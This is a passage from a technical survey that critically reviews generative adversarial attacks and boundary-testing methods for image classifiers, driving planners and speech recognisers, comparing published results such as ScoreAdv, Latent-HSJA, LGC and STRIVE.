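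An earlier attack called ACA approximates the gradient with less computation by skipping the denoiser's derivatives and multiplying the gradient at the finished latent by a constant. Gradient checkpointing keeps the exact derivatives but stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest, which saves memory but takes longer. Jiang and colleagues tried both and got transfer rates about 12 points higher with checkpointing. However, they used 50 steps with the approximation and 10 with checkpointing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of gradient quality.

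It is also unclear whether longer chains help. Pan and colleagues found that attacks generally get stronger with depth. Jiang and colleagues found that more than ten steps weakened their checkpointed attack, which they blame on errors that build up over a long chain of gradients.

### Likeness first, attack second

Jiang's group thought that earlier diffusion attacks failed to balance staying close to the photograph with fooling the classifier. When one loss combines both aims, the search can fool the classifier by ruining the likeness. Giving likeness more weight preserved it better, but the adversarial examples transferred less well.

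Their method, Adversary Preferences Alignment, handles the aims in two stages. The first stage trains a small set of additional weights in the denoiser (LoRA) to predict the noise in noised copies of the one photograph under attack. The denoiser then tends to return to that photograph even when $z_T$ is changed. The second stage freezes these weights, obtains $z_T$ by inversion and changes it to find an image that the surrogate gets wrong. It makes ten updates, each of which moves every entry of $z_T$ by at most 0.04. The method also caps each entry's total change at 0.4, but this cap has no effect because ten updates can't exceed it.

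In the second stage, the classifier's gradient also adjusts the predicted noise during the last ten denoising steps. The loss also averages over the estimates $\hat z_0$ from different steps, mixed with the final image, to avoid overfitting the search to one surrogate.

The tests covered ten ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the average success rate on the nine models other than the surrogate, in per cent.

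| Surrogate | ACA | Alignment, skipped gradient | Alignment, checkpointed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 56.9 | 65.9 | 77.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 54.4 | 72.1 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 75.3 | 88.0 |
| ViT-B | 58.7 | 66.2 | 74.8 |

The classifiers got 6.8% of the unaltered photographs wrong on average, and these ordinary errors are part of every figure.

Separating the two aims seems to have improved the likeness more than the transfer. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LPIPS fell from 0.37 for ACA to 0.23 for the checkpointed version. Without guidance at each step or averaging over the estimates, the second stage transferred only 48.3% of the time, less than ACA. Guidance alone raised this to 54.9%, averaging alone to 62.4%, and both together to 75.3%.

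### Steering every step

ScoreAdv starts from random noise and a class label. Huang and Tang use a class-conditional diffusion model that works directly on pixels. At each step the model first computes a less noisy image $\bar x_{t-1}$ by classifier-free guidance towards the true class $y$. The attack then moves this image towards the wrong class:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\bar x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2\,s_a\,\nabla\log p_f\big(y_{\text{target}}\mid\bar x_{t-1}\big).$$

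Here $p_f$ is the target model's probability, $\sigma_t$ is the size of the noise at that step, and $s_a=0.3$ sets the strength. The label $y$ stays fixed, as in Song's method. After the last step, the attack adds noise to the finished image, shifts it towards the wrong class and starts another round, for three rounds in all.

The gradient goes through the target model but not the denoiser, so the attack avoids the memory problem. However, it queries the classifier on noisy images, which are unlike the classifier's training data. For this reason, Huang and Tang measure similarity on the estimated clean image when they attack face recognisers, but their rule for classifiers uses the noisy image.

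A user can also supply a reference photograph. A saliency map $m$ marks the regions that matter most for recognising the true class, and the method blends

$$x_{t-1}=(1-m)\odot\tilde x_{t-1}+m\odot x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1},$$

where $x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}$ is the photograph with a matching amount of noise. Like Qiu's feature-map interpolation, this gives every location its own weight, but the method computes the weights from the photograph and does not search them.

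With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv succeeded 97.6% of the time on that model and an average of 51.2% of the time on nine other classifiers. On those nine, AdvDiff, which also guides the denoising, averaged 49.7%, and DiffAttack averaged 45.6%. With the other three surrogates, ScoreAdv's average ranged from 49.8% to 57.3%. The search aims for a chosen wrong class, but Huang and Tang do not specify whether an image that transfers must produce that class or just any wrong class, which is much easier with 1,000 classes.

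Their figure for DiffAttack is close to the 45.9% in Shaar's experiment without the surrogate, although the two groups tested different sets of classifiers. DiffAttack can therefore serve as a rough baseline. By that comparison, ScoreAdv is slightly stronger, and Latent Transfer Attack is much stronger but makes larger changes.

Huang and Tang report a PSNR of 30.8 decibels for ScoreAdv, which corresponds to a typical change of about seven brightness levels. That is surprisingly small for a method that redraws everything outside the salient regions.

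### Text in place of attributes

A text embedding can serve as an attribute vector. A user can request a snowy street or an old car in words, without training an editor on labelled attributes. There are three ways to search this space.

One approach is to search over text prompts. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) uses a genetic algorithm that recombines and mutates prompts and keeps those whose images mislead the classifier. The method needs no gradients from the generator, so it works with commercial generators, and the successful prompts are readable.

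A second way is to adjust the embedding by gradient. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) adds one free token to the prompt "A photo of a" plus the class name. The token's embedding starts at zero and moves in small steps along the sign of the gradient. This search tests the generator, but other work uses the same idea to test classifiers. According to *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), SD-NAE passes the gradient back through every denoising step. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) changes the embedding of the class name, first to cause an error and then, with momentum, to refine the result.

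Jiang and colleagues' text variant has the clearest measurements. It keeps the first stage, then searches the text embedding instead of $z_T$. The table compares the two searches with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. SSIM measures structural similarity to the original photograph, and 1 means identical.

| Search | Success on the surrogate (%) | Success on nine other models (%) | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
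| Noise $z_T$ | 99.7 | 88.0 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Text embedding | 99.5 | 62.1 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Adversarial examples from the text search transfer much less often than those from the noise search, but slightly more often than ACA's (59.5%), with about a quarter of the perceptual change. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to the text affecting the image only indirectly, through the noise that the denoiser predicts.

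The result looks more like the small hidden changes suspected in SemanticAdv than a change of meaning. The text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers, and an optimised embedding need not match any sentence. The text search also hardly changes the pictures. The first stage alone, with no attack, already reduces SSIM to 0.85, and the text search lowers it by only another 0.03.

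The third way is to blend two embeddings, which is the closest match to attribute-space interpolation. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) takes two prompts on opposite sides of a semantic boundary and forms

$$e_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,e_1+\alpha\,e_2.$$

A binary search over $\alpha$ then finds a blend near the boundary. The method is meant to check which text-to-image model a service really runs. The same search could look for where a classifier's prediction changes, but the change would be an error only if people still saw the original class.

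A straight line may not be the best path between two prompt embeddings. *Which Way from B to A* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion's image generator ignores the order of the vectors in an embedding. For example, the embeddings $(p,q)$ and $(q,p)$ give the same image, but their midpoint replaces both vectors with $(p+q)/2$ and may give a different one. The paper therefore treats each embedding as an unordered set of points and uses optimal transport, which pairs up the points so as to keep the total movement small. In this example, it would pair each vector with its identical copy, so nothing would move.

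Directions inside the denoiser can also replace named attributes. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) finds them from examples with and without an attribute, or from images labelled by an attribute classifier. This reintroduces both a separate attribute model and entanglement. According to *SCALEX* (2025), such directions are harder to define than in a GAN because a diffusion model forms the image over many steps and under several inputs, so there is no single latent code to move.

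### What the new generators cost

The most obvious drawback of diffusion-based search is the time it takes. On one graphics card, Shaar and colleagues measured 68 seconds per image for DiffAttack and 38 for their own method, compared with 0.5 to 23 seconds for the pixel attacks. ScoreAdv needs about 6,000 passes through the denoiser for one image because it runs three rounds of 1,000 steps, with two noise predictions per step.

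Reconstruction also loses detail before any search begins. When Shaar and colleagues only encoded and decoded their photographs, PSNR was 26.0 decibels, and the classifiers' average error rate was 10.2%. Some of those errors would have occurred on the originals too. Jiang's first stage had a smaller effect on the classifiers, whose error rate rose from 6.8% to 7.6%.

Drift in content is more serious because it can change the correct label. Jiang and colleagues show that adding a little noise to $z_T$ can turn a near-perfect reconstruction into a noticeably different picture, and they designed their first stage to prevent this. ScoreAdv's guidance adds a further risk because it pushes the image towards the wrong class while the class label pulls it back. *NatADiff* (2025), which deliberately guides images into the region between two classes, reports that features of the wrong class become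 more common as an image nears the classifier's boundary, so a search with the target class "tower" may succeed by drawing part of a tower.

Human labels would show how often the label changes. Shaar and colleagues asked eight people whether images looked modified, but not what the images showed, and Huang and Tang relied on automatic measures of quality. A changed label is less likely when LPIPS is low, so the text search is probably the safest of these methods. The more heavily altered images from VGG-16 need checking most.

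## Searching when only the model's answers are visible

Most of the searches described so far use gradients or the target model's probabilities, but a commercial service may return only the top label. In this decision-based setting, a change that lowers the probability of "cat" from 99% to 60% leaves the label at "cat", so the searcher can't tell that the change helped. The label is informative only near the decision boundary, where the label changes. Decision-based searches therefore find the boundary first and then move along it.

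### Bisecting a path

Suppose the latent code $z_0$ gives an image that the model labels correctly, and $z_1$ gives an image with another label. The straight path between them is

$$z(t)=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,z_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

The search generates the image at the midpoint, $t=0.5$, and queries the model. If the label is still correct, it must change between 0.5 and 1. Otherwise it must change between 0 and 0.5. The search keeps the half with the change and repeats. Ten halvings locate a change to within 1/1,024 of the path, whereas checking every point at that spacing would take over 1,000 queries. The same procedure works for a path between two attribute vectors.

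Bisection assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same image. If a service adds random noise to its inputs, one misleading answer can send the search into the wrong half, and later steps can't undo the mistake.

If the label changes several times along the path, bisection will still find one of the changes, because one end of the interval always has the correct label and the other doesn't, but it may miss the one nearest the start. Suppose the model is wrong between $t=0.2$ and $t=0.3$, right again until 0.7, and wrong from there on. The midpoint gets the correct label, so the search discards the first half and ends at 0.7, which is 3.5 times as far from the start as the nearest error. Checking 19 evenly spaced points first would reveal the nearer error, though it could still miss errors in stretches shorter than 0.05.

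People's labels also change along the path. Suppose that on the path from a 5 to a 6, the model's answer changes at 0.42 and people's labels change at 0.55. Images between those points are adversarial examples, because people see a 5 and the model's answer is "6". If the model's answer instead changes at 0.55 and people's labels change at 0.42, the image just past the model's change looks like a 6, so the answer "6" is correct.

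### Moving along the boundary

One path gives one boundary point, and there may be others much closer to the original image. The pixel attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) looks for them by repeating three steps:

1. Bisect between the current misclassified image and the original to reach the boundary.
2. Make small random changes there, and use the model's answers to estimate the normal, the direction that points straight across the boundary.
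3. Step along the normal into the region of wrong answers, shortening the step until the model gives a wrong answer.

If $b$ is the boundary point and $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are random directions, the estimated normal is

$$\hat n=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(b+\sigma u_i)\,u_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is a small step size and $\phi$ is $+1$ if the model gives the wrong answer sought and $-1$ otherwise. Suppose the boundary is a vertical line with wrong answers on its right, and the random directions are $(1,2)$, $(1,-2)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The first two cross the line and keep their signs, while the others are reversed to $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. The average is $(1,0)$, which points straight across.

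On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, the median $L_2$ distance from the original fell to 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000. Boundary Attack, an earlier method that walks randomly along the boundary, reached 2.78 and 0.27 at the same query counts.

The estimate gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 random directions and a flat boundary, the estimate will typically be about 89 degrees from the true normal in the 196,608 dimensions of a 256 by 256 pixel image, barely better than a random guess, which would be about 90 degrees off. In a latent space of 9,216 dimensions, it will be about 85 degrees off, and the pixel search would need 21 times as many queries to match that accuracy. This is a good reason to try the same loop in a latent space.

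### Latent-HSJA

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, ran this loop in the latent space of StyleGAN2 and called the method Latent-HSJA. It takes a source photograph, whose content should stay recognisable, and a target photograph, whose label the model should give. An encoder network turns them into codes $w_{\text{src}}$ and $w_{\text{trg}}$, each with 18 layers of 512 numbers. The search begins at $w_{\text{trg}}$, where the model already gives the target label, and moves towards the source:

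$$\min_{w_{\text{adv}}}\ \|w_{\text{adv}}-w_{\text{src}}\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad F(G(w_{\text{adv}}))=y_{\text{trg}}.$$

Here $F$ returns only the model's top label. The search stays within the region with the target label, so the success rate is 100% by construction. The useful measure is therefore how closely the final image resembles the source after a given number of queries.

Na and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 that recognises 307 celebrities with 87.8% accuracy. The table compares their method with HopSkipJumpAttack. SIM is a face-recognition network's similarity score (higher is better), and LPIPS is the perceptual distance used earlier (lower is better).

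| Queries | SIM, pixel search | SIM, latent search | LPIPS, pixel search | LPIPS, latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The latent search does better with few queries, but the pixel search is ahead on SIM after 10,000 queries and on LPIPS after 20,000. The latent search hardly improves after 5,000 queries, probably because it is already near the closest boundary point that StyleGAN2 can produce. Na and colleagues suggest starting with the latent search and finishing with a pixel attack.

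The comparison also favours the latent search, because Na and colleagues compared its images with $G(w_{\text{src}})$, the generator's reconstruction of the source, but compared the pixel attack's images with the original photograph. The latent search's scores therefore exclude any error the encoder and generator introduced before the search began.

Na and colleagues ran a test on Clarifai's celebrity recogniser with the company's permission. Five random pairs of photographs averaged a SIM of 0.694 and an LPIPS of 0.125 after about 20,000 queries. Each search would cost about $20 at the quoted price of $0.001 per query. They conclude that the service is more robust than their own model. Five pairs are too few to establish this, and the service chooses among more than 10,000 people, while their model chooses among 307.

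The method also needs a starting image with the target label. Random faces can provide one, as 1,000 samples from a StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ covered 242 of the 307 identities. The classifier has no "unknown" label and must assign every face to one of its 307 people, which helps explain this coverage. Na and colleagues point out that such a face isn't an adversarial example in itself, because it may resemble the target.

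Na and colleagues also attacked a gender classifier, but no human raters labelled the results. A path from a man's face to a woman's passes through ambiguous faces, and a classifier with 98.6% accuracy probably changes its label near the point where people would. SIM measures identity, so it doesn't show whether people would still see the original gender. Na and colleagues acknowledge that some of their images were unsatisfactory even when the latent distance was small.

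### Latent Geometric Chords

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, address the reconstruction loss. Their method, LGC, uses an autoencoder with encoder $E$ and decoder $G$, trained on ImageNet. It encodes the photograph $x_0$ as $z_s=E(x_0)$ and sends the model

$$x=\mathrm{clip}\big(x_0+G(z)-G(z_s)\big),$$

where clip keeps the pixels in their valid range. The search changes $z$, and only the difference between two decoded images reaches the photograph. At $z=z_s$ the difference is zero and the model receives the exact original.

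The untargeted search moves from $z_s$ in a random direction until the label changes, then bisects back to a boundary point $z_b$. It estimates the normal to the boundary there from the model's answers, as above. It then looks for the next boundary point on a semicircle whose diameter runs from $z_s$ to $z_b$, in the plane that also contains the normal. If the diameter has length $d$ and the line from $z_s$ to a point on the semicircle makes an angle $\psi$ with it, that point is $d\cos\psi$ from $z_s$. Every new point is therefore at least as close to $z_s$ as the old one. The search uses bisection on $\psi$ to find where the label changes, then starts again from that point.

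The semicircle is a sensible choice because it contains the boundary point closest to $z_s$ if the boundary is flat. The shortest line from $z_s$ to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, and every point that forms a right angle with the two ends of a diameter lies on the circle. Curved boundaries and poor estimates of the normal require further rounds. Round $t$ uses $30\sqrt t$ queries to estimate the normal, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows about 60 rounds.

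Khine and colleagues attacked four ImageNet classifiers, using 200 photographs per classifier for untargeted attacks and 200 pairs for targeted ones. The table gives averages for two of the classifiers. LGC takes the semicircle from CGBA, a pixel attack.

| Model and goal | Attack | $L_2$ at 1,000 queries | $L_2$ at 10,000 | SSIM at 10,000 | LPIPS at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 29.0 | 4.7 | 0.936 | 0.082 |
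| | CGBA | 23.0 | 9.5 | 0.892 | 0.147 |
| | LGC | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.997 | 0.015 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 61.9 | 21.6 | 0.726 | 0.290 |
| | CGBA | 88.5 | 77.9 | 0.326 | 0.651 |
| | LGC | 65.9 | 12.8 | 0.960 | 0.075 |
| Vision transformer, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 28.6 | 4.6 | 0.940 | 0.081 |
| | CGBA | 13.2 | 1.7 | 0.993 | 0.019 |
| | LGC | 11.0 | 3.1 | 0.996 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer, targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 52.2 | 10.7 | 0.847 | 0.172 |
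| | CGBA | 60.5 | 13.7 | 0.841 | 0.210 |
| | LGC | 44.2 | 6.3 | 0.988 | 0.029 |

LGC has the best SSIM and LPIPS in all four comparisons. It also has the smallest $L_2$ distance at 10,000 queries, except in the untargeted attack on the transformer, where CGBA's distance is little more than half of LGC's. Khine and colleagues say that LGC's changes are six times smaller in the targeted attack on ResNet-50, but they are comparing it with CGBA, which barely improved between 1,000 and 10,000 queries and may have had unsuitable settings. Compared with HopSkipJumpAttack, the stronger baseline in this attack, LGC's changes are 1.7 times smaller.

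Khine and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the image also meets a similarity threshold. For targeted attacks, the threshold is an SSIM of at least 0.75 in one set of tests and an LPIPS of at most 0.3 in another. They report that under strict thresholds LGC succeeds almost every time, while HopSkipJumpAttack and CGBA fail entirely. That may be true at small query budgets, but it can't be true at all of them. HopSkipJumpAttack's average SSIM against the transformer was 0.847 at 10,000 queries, and since SSIM can't exceed 1, at least 39% of its images must have met the 0.75 threshold. CGBA would also have done better under an $L_2$ threshold in the untargeted attack on the transformer.

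A separate comparison on faces includes Latent-HSJA but is weaker evidence. The baseline scores match those in Na's paper to three decimal places, so Khine's group probably copied them instead of rerunning the attacks. Those scores compare Latent-HSJA's images with reconstructions, and the two groups seem to mean different things by SIM, which Khine and colleagues describe as structural similarity. On gender classification, Latent-HSJA has the better LPIPS at 1,000 queries (0.052 against LGC's 0.111), but LGC is ahead from 3,000 queries on.

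One step of the targeted attack may also require more than black-box access. The search needs a starting code that gives the target label. When encoding a target photograph fails to produce one, Khine and colleagues adjust the code with up to 50 steps of Adam on a cross-entropy loss, which requires a classifier's gradients. If those gradients come from the target model, the attack on those images uses more than the model's labels.

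### The dimension theorem

Khine and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why adding differences helps. Let the latent code have $k$ numbers, and let $\mathcal M$ be the set of all images the decoder can produce. If the decoder is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a fixed limit on how fast its output can change, then $\mathcal M$ has dimension at most $k$. The set of differences between any two decoded images,

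$$\mathcal C=\{G(z)-G(z')\},$$

then has dimension at most $2k$, because two codes with $k$ numbers each determine a difference. Khine and colleagues conclude that their method expands the search space to as many as $2k$ dimensions and so avoids a bottleneck.

The theorem gives only an upper bound. If the decoder is linear, its outputs form a flat $k$-dimensional sheet through the origin. The difference between any two points on the sheet is also on the sheet, so the dimension of $\mathcal C$ is still at most $k$. Even when $\mathcal C$ has more than $k$ dimensions, the proof doesn't show that the additional directions lead to errors.

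A more serious problem is that the attack doesn't search all of $\mathcal C$. For a given photograph, $z_s$ is fixed and only $z$ varies. Before clipping, the images the attack can reach are $\mathcal M$ shifted by the constant $x_0-G(z_s)$. A shift doesn't change a set's dimension, so the search still has at most $k$ dimensions. The benefit must come from the shift, which makes the search start at the real photograph. Khine's example images without the added difference are blurred and discoloured, which fits this explanation.

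The shift also means that the final image, $x_0+G(z)-G(z_s)$, is usually not one the decoder can produce, so a realistic $G(z)$ doesn't guarantee a realistic result. If the decoder moves the outline of a dog, adding the difference to the photograph removes the blurred old outline and adds the new one, but the fine fur stays where it was. Realism therefore has to be measured on the final image. SSIM and LPIPS measure similarity to the original, which is a good enough substitute for realism when the change is tiny. It is less informative for the targeted attack on ResNet-50 at 1,000 queries, where LGC's SSIM is only 0.70.

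When the change is tiny, though, it's doubtful that LGC changes the picture's meaning at all. An $L_2$ distance of 2.4 over 150,528 pixel values means that a typical value changes by about 1.6 brightness levels out of 255. Khine and colleagues call their changes semantic, but they look more like pixel perturbations shaped by the decoder, similar to the one suspected in SemanticAdv.

### Boundary inputs as software tests

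Software testers check boundaries because mistakes are most likely there. If a program should accept ages from 18 to 65, a tester will try 17, 18, 65 and 66. An image classifier has no such list of limits, so testers use a generator to find inputs close to the point where the classifier's answer changes.

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, do this with a tool called Mimicry. It samples an image of one class from a class-conditional StyleGAN, takes the classifier's second most likely class as the target, and blends the two latent codes with a separate weight for each layer. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights to minimise

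$$\frac{|p_1-p_2|}{p_1+p_2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two classes. The value is zero at a tie. Mimicry therefore needs probabilities, not just labels, and it may use up to 15,000 predictions for each test image. A second objective favours weights unlike those already tried.

A tie can be correct, for example when people can't decide whether a digit is a 5 or a 6. Weißl and colleagues asked about 20 people per dataset which classes they recognised in the images. The table gives the average scores as percentages, and "any class" means people saw at least one of the dataset's classes.

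| Dataset | Original class | Target class | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.0 | 42.2 | 96.5 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 41.7 | 28.0 | 94.4 |
| SVHN | 24.0 | 32.5 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 8.9 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 18.8 | 6.4 | 71.1 |

On MNIST, people saw the two classes about equally often, so the classifier's boundary is roughly where people's is. On CIFAR-10, people saw the original class five times as often as the target, though the classifier rated the two about equally likely, which makes this result more interesting for a tester. The ImageNet result is hard to interpret because people saw some other class in nearly half of the ratings, and the ten classes include three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, which many people can't tell apart.

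Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, use bisection directly. They blend the code of an image with that of a rival class and search for the smallest blending weight that changes the label. They also test truncation, which pulls a code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w).$$

A smaller $\psi$ gives more typical, less varied images. Human reviewers judged 25 boundary images at each setting, and the table shows how many they accepted as plausible.

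| Dataset | No truncation | $\psi=0.8$ | $\psi=0.6$ | $\psi=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 | 16 | 20 | 17 |
| FashionMNIST | 23 | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 16 | 17 | 16 |

Truncation seems to help on MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 differences could easily be chance. The paper also reports a "fault rate" of 2.18% on MNIST without truncation. This is 11 accepted images divided by 504 starting codes, so it measures how productive the search was, not how often the classifier fails.

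A generated image can look plausible but no longer match the label it was meant to keep. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured the two properties separately with 220 assessors, two for each image. One of the five tools they tested was Sinvad, which adds noise to the latent code of a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder trained so that random codes also give plausible images. When Sinvad started from house numbers showing a 5, the assessors accepted 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. About 8% of its supposed failures were therefore real errors by the classifier, excluding images on which the assessors disagreed.

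Two automatic validators accepted all of these images. They check whether an image resembles the training data, and a clear 1 does, even if it was meant to be a 5. On MNIST, Sinvad kept the label in 58% of valid images, compared with 99% for DLFuzz, which makes small pixel changes. All the digit tests started from 5s, so the rates may differ for other digits.

The choice of generator matters too. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola et al., 2024) compares VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. The same evolutionary search, which again used class probabilities, was run with each, and 364 people assessed the images. The simpler generators did well on MNIST and SVHN. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that were valid, kept their label and were misclassified.

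## Text, speech and traffic scenes

Researchers have run the same kind of search with generators of street views, traffic, speech and text. In each case they need a way to tell whether the target model's answer is wrong.

### Street images

Qiu and colleagues also tested SemanticAdv on a segmentation model for street scenes, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The generator takes a map of these classes as its condition, so an edit means drawing a new object into the map. In one example, they inserted a car beside a pedestrian and blended the feature maps (1,024 channels of 16 by 16 entries) from before and after the edit until the model missed the pedestrian. In another, an inserted car made the model label a cyclist as a pedestrian.

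With an ideal generator, the edited map would correctly label the new image, so nobody would have to do it by hand. The pedestrian stands in the same place on both maps, so the blend should keep them visible, but a real generator may draw them badly. The main paper shows only these two examples and reports no success rate, so it's unclear how often the search works or how often the generator causes the failure.

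### Traffic that makes a planner crash

In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) search over how cars move instead of how a street looks. Their method, STRIVE, tests a planner, the part of a self-driving system that predicts what other vehicles will do and chooses the car's path.

The generator is a conditional VAE trained on nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. It is conditioned on the road map and the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement. Each vehicle also has a latent code of 32 numbers, and the decoder turns the codes into the next six seconds of traffic. The decoder outputs accelerations, which a simple physical model of a steered vehicle converts into paths, so even an unusual code can't make a car jump sideways.

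The search starts from a recorded scene and changes the codes of all the other vehicles to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{init}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}}.$$

The first term pulls vehicles towards the planner's car:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{i,t}\delta^i_t\,\|y^i_t-\hat y_t\|^2,\qquad \delta^i_t=\frac{\exp(-\|y^i_t-\hat y_t\|)}{\sum_{j,s}\exp(-\|y^j_s-\hat y_s\|)},$$

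where $y^i_t$ is the position of vehicle $i$ at time $t$ and $\hat y_t$ is the estimated position of the planner's car. The weights $\delta$ favour the vehicle and moment closest to a collision. With just two candidates, 2 and 5 metres away, the weights would be about 0.95 and 0.05. Nobody has to choose the attacking vehicle in advance. The other terms penalise codes that are unlikely under the traffic model, distance from the recorded scene, and driving off the road or into other vehicles.

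The planner is a black box, so it provides no gradient. Rempe and colleagues therefore represent it in the traffic model as one more vehicle and keep adjusting that vehicle's code to match the real planner's path. For a planner that follows hand-written rules, the two paths differed by 1.23 metres on average.

In traffic scenes, the counterpart of label preservation is the requirement that a better driver could have avoided the crash. A car boxed in by others will crash whatever its planner does. After finding a collision, STRIVE keeps the other vehicles on their paths and searches for a path that the tested car could have taken to avoid it. If it finds none, it discards the scene.

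The group first narrowed 1,200 scenes to fewer than 500 in which a crash looked feasible. In those scenes, the search raised the rule-based planner's crash rate from 1.2% to 27.4%, and the second search found a way to avoid 86.8% of the crashes. Fewer than 10% of the original scenes therefore produced an avoidable crash.

An "avoidable" scene is one that some car could have escaped, but not necessarily this planner. The second search is given the future paths of all the other vehicles, while the planner has to predict them. The rule-based planner also can't change lanes, so it may be unable to follow the path that the search found. Scenes that the planner can't escape can still be useful to an engineer. Most of the head-on scenes used for tuning ended in a crash under every planner setting that the group tried, which pointed to the planner's inability to change lanes.

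The attacking car may also drive unrealistically, because the penalty on unlikely codes is up to 200 times weaker for a vehicle close to colliding. Rempe and colleagues say their training data contained no collisions, so a strong penalty made crashes hard to produce. Their ablation suggests they could have used a stronger penalty than they did. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{init}}$ off, applying the full penalty to the attacker lowered the crash rate only from 34.6% to 30.5%. On the 33 scenes where every version of the search caused a crash, it also reduced the attacker's negative log-likelihood, a measure of how unusual its driving is, from 579 to 89.

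STRIVE's learned traffic model makes its attacks more realistic than physics alone. A simpler method searches over one car's accelerations without the traffic model. In 139 scenes where both methods caused a crash, the simpler method's attacker accelerated about twice as hard as STRIVE's and left the drivable area in 16.5% of scenes, compared with 10.8% for STRIVE.

### Newer traffic generators

Many later methods use diffusion models. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes several, including DiffScene, which steers denoising towards dangerous scenes while enforcing traffic rules and physical realism. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) reports an adversariality score of 38.2 for its method against a rule-based planner, compared with 22.7 for STRIVE. *RiskFlow* (2026) generates a scene in one step to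 avoid repeated denoising.

The conditions have also become more specific. *LD-Scene* (2025) uses a language model to guide the diffusion, and *CrashDiffuser* (2026) conditions on the type of collision (head, rear or side). *CCFM* (2026) forces one vehicle into a chosen type of collision and lets the learned traffic model control the others, much as STRIVE relaxes its realism penalty for the attacker. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) changes the starting scene and then simulates the drive with fixed driving policies. This seems promising for keeping the driving realistic, because the search doesn't steer any car into the crash.

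*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) provides indirect evidence that planners can learn to avoid such crashes. Training on scenes aimed at the planner reduced collisions in a separate simulated test from 28.0% to 12.2% for the planner SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. If most of the generated crashes had been unavoidable, training on them should have helped much less. Adversarial scenes aimed at no particular planner reduced SparseDrive's rate to 19.1% but left DiffusionDrive's at 38.8%. However, the training labels for those scenes were recorded paths that don't react to the danger, unlike the labels for the planner-specific scenes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of aiming at a planner.

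### Speech

*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) varies prosody, which includes the rhythm, pitch and loudness of speech. The condition is a list of numbers that describes the prosody over time, so a longer recording can have a longer list. The generator takes the original recording and the list, and returns the same words with a different delivery. The search is black-box and combines an evolutionary algorithm with estimated gradients. To preserve the label, the search changes only the prosody settings, and its loss includes an automatic score of how natural the speech sounds.

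The attacks were all targeted. Against five transcription systems, the search produced the chosen wrong phrase in 79.7 to 90.6% of cases, averaging 84.9%. It succeeded more often when the wrong phrase sounded like the original. Against two speaker recognisers, it passed the recording off as a chosen other person in 99.2% of cases, which appears to mean two failures in 240 attempts. Recordings played through a loudspeaker succeeded much less often, in 56.8% of cases at half a metre and 30.4% at two metres.

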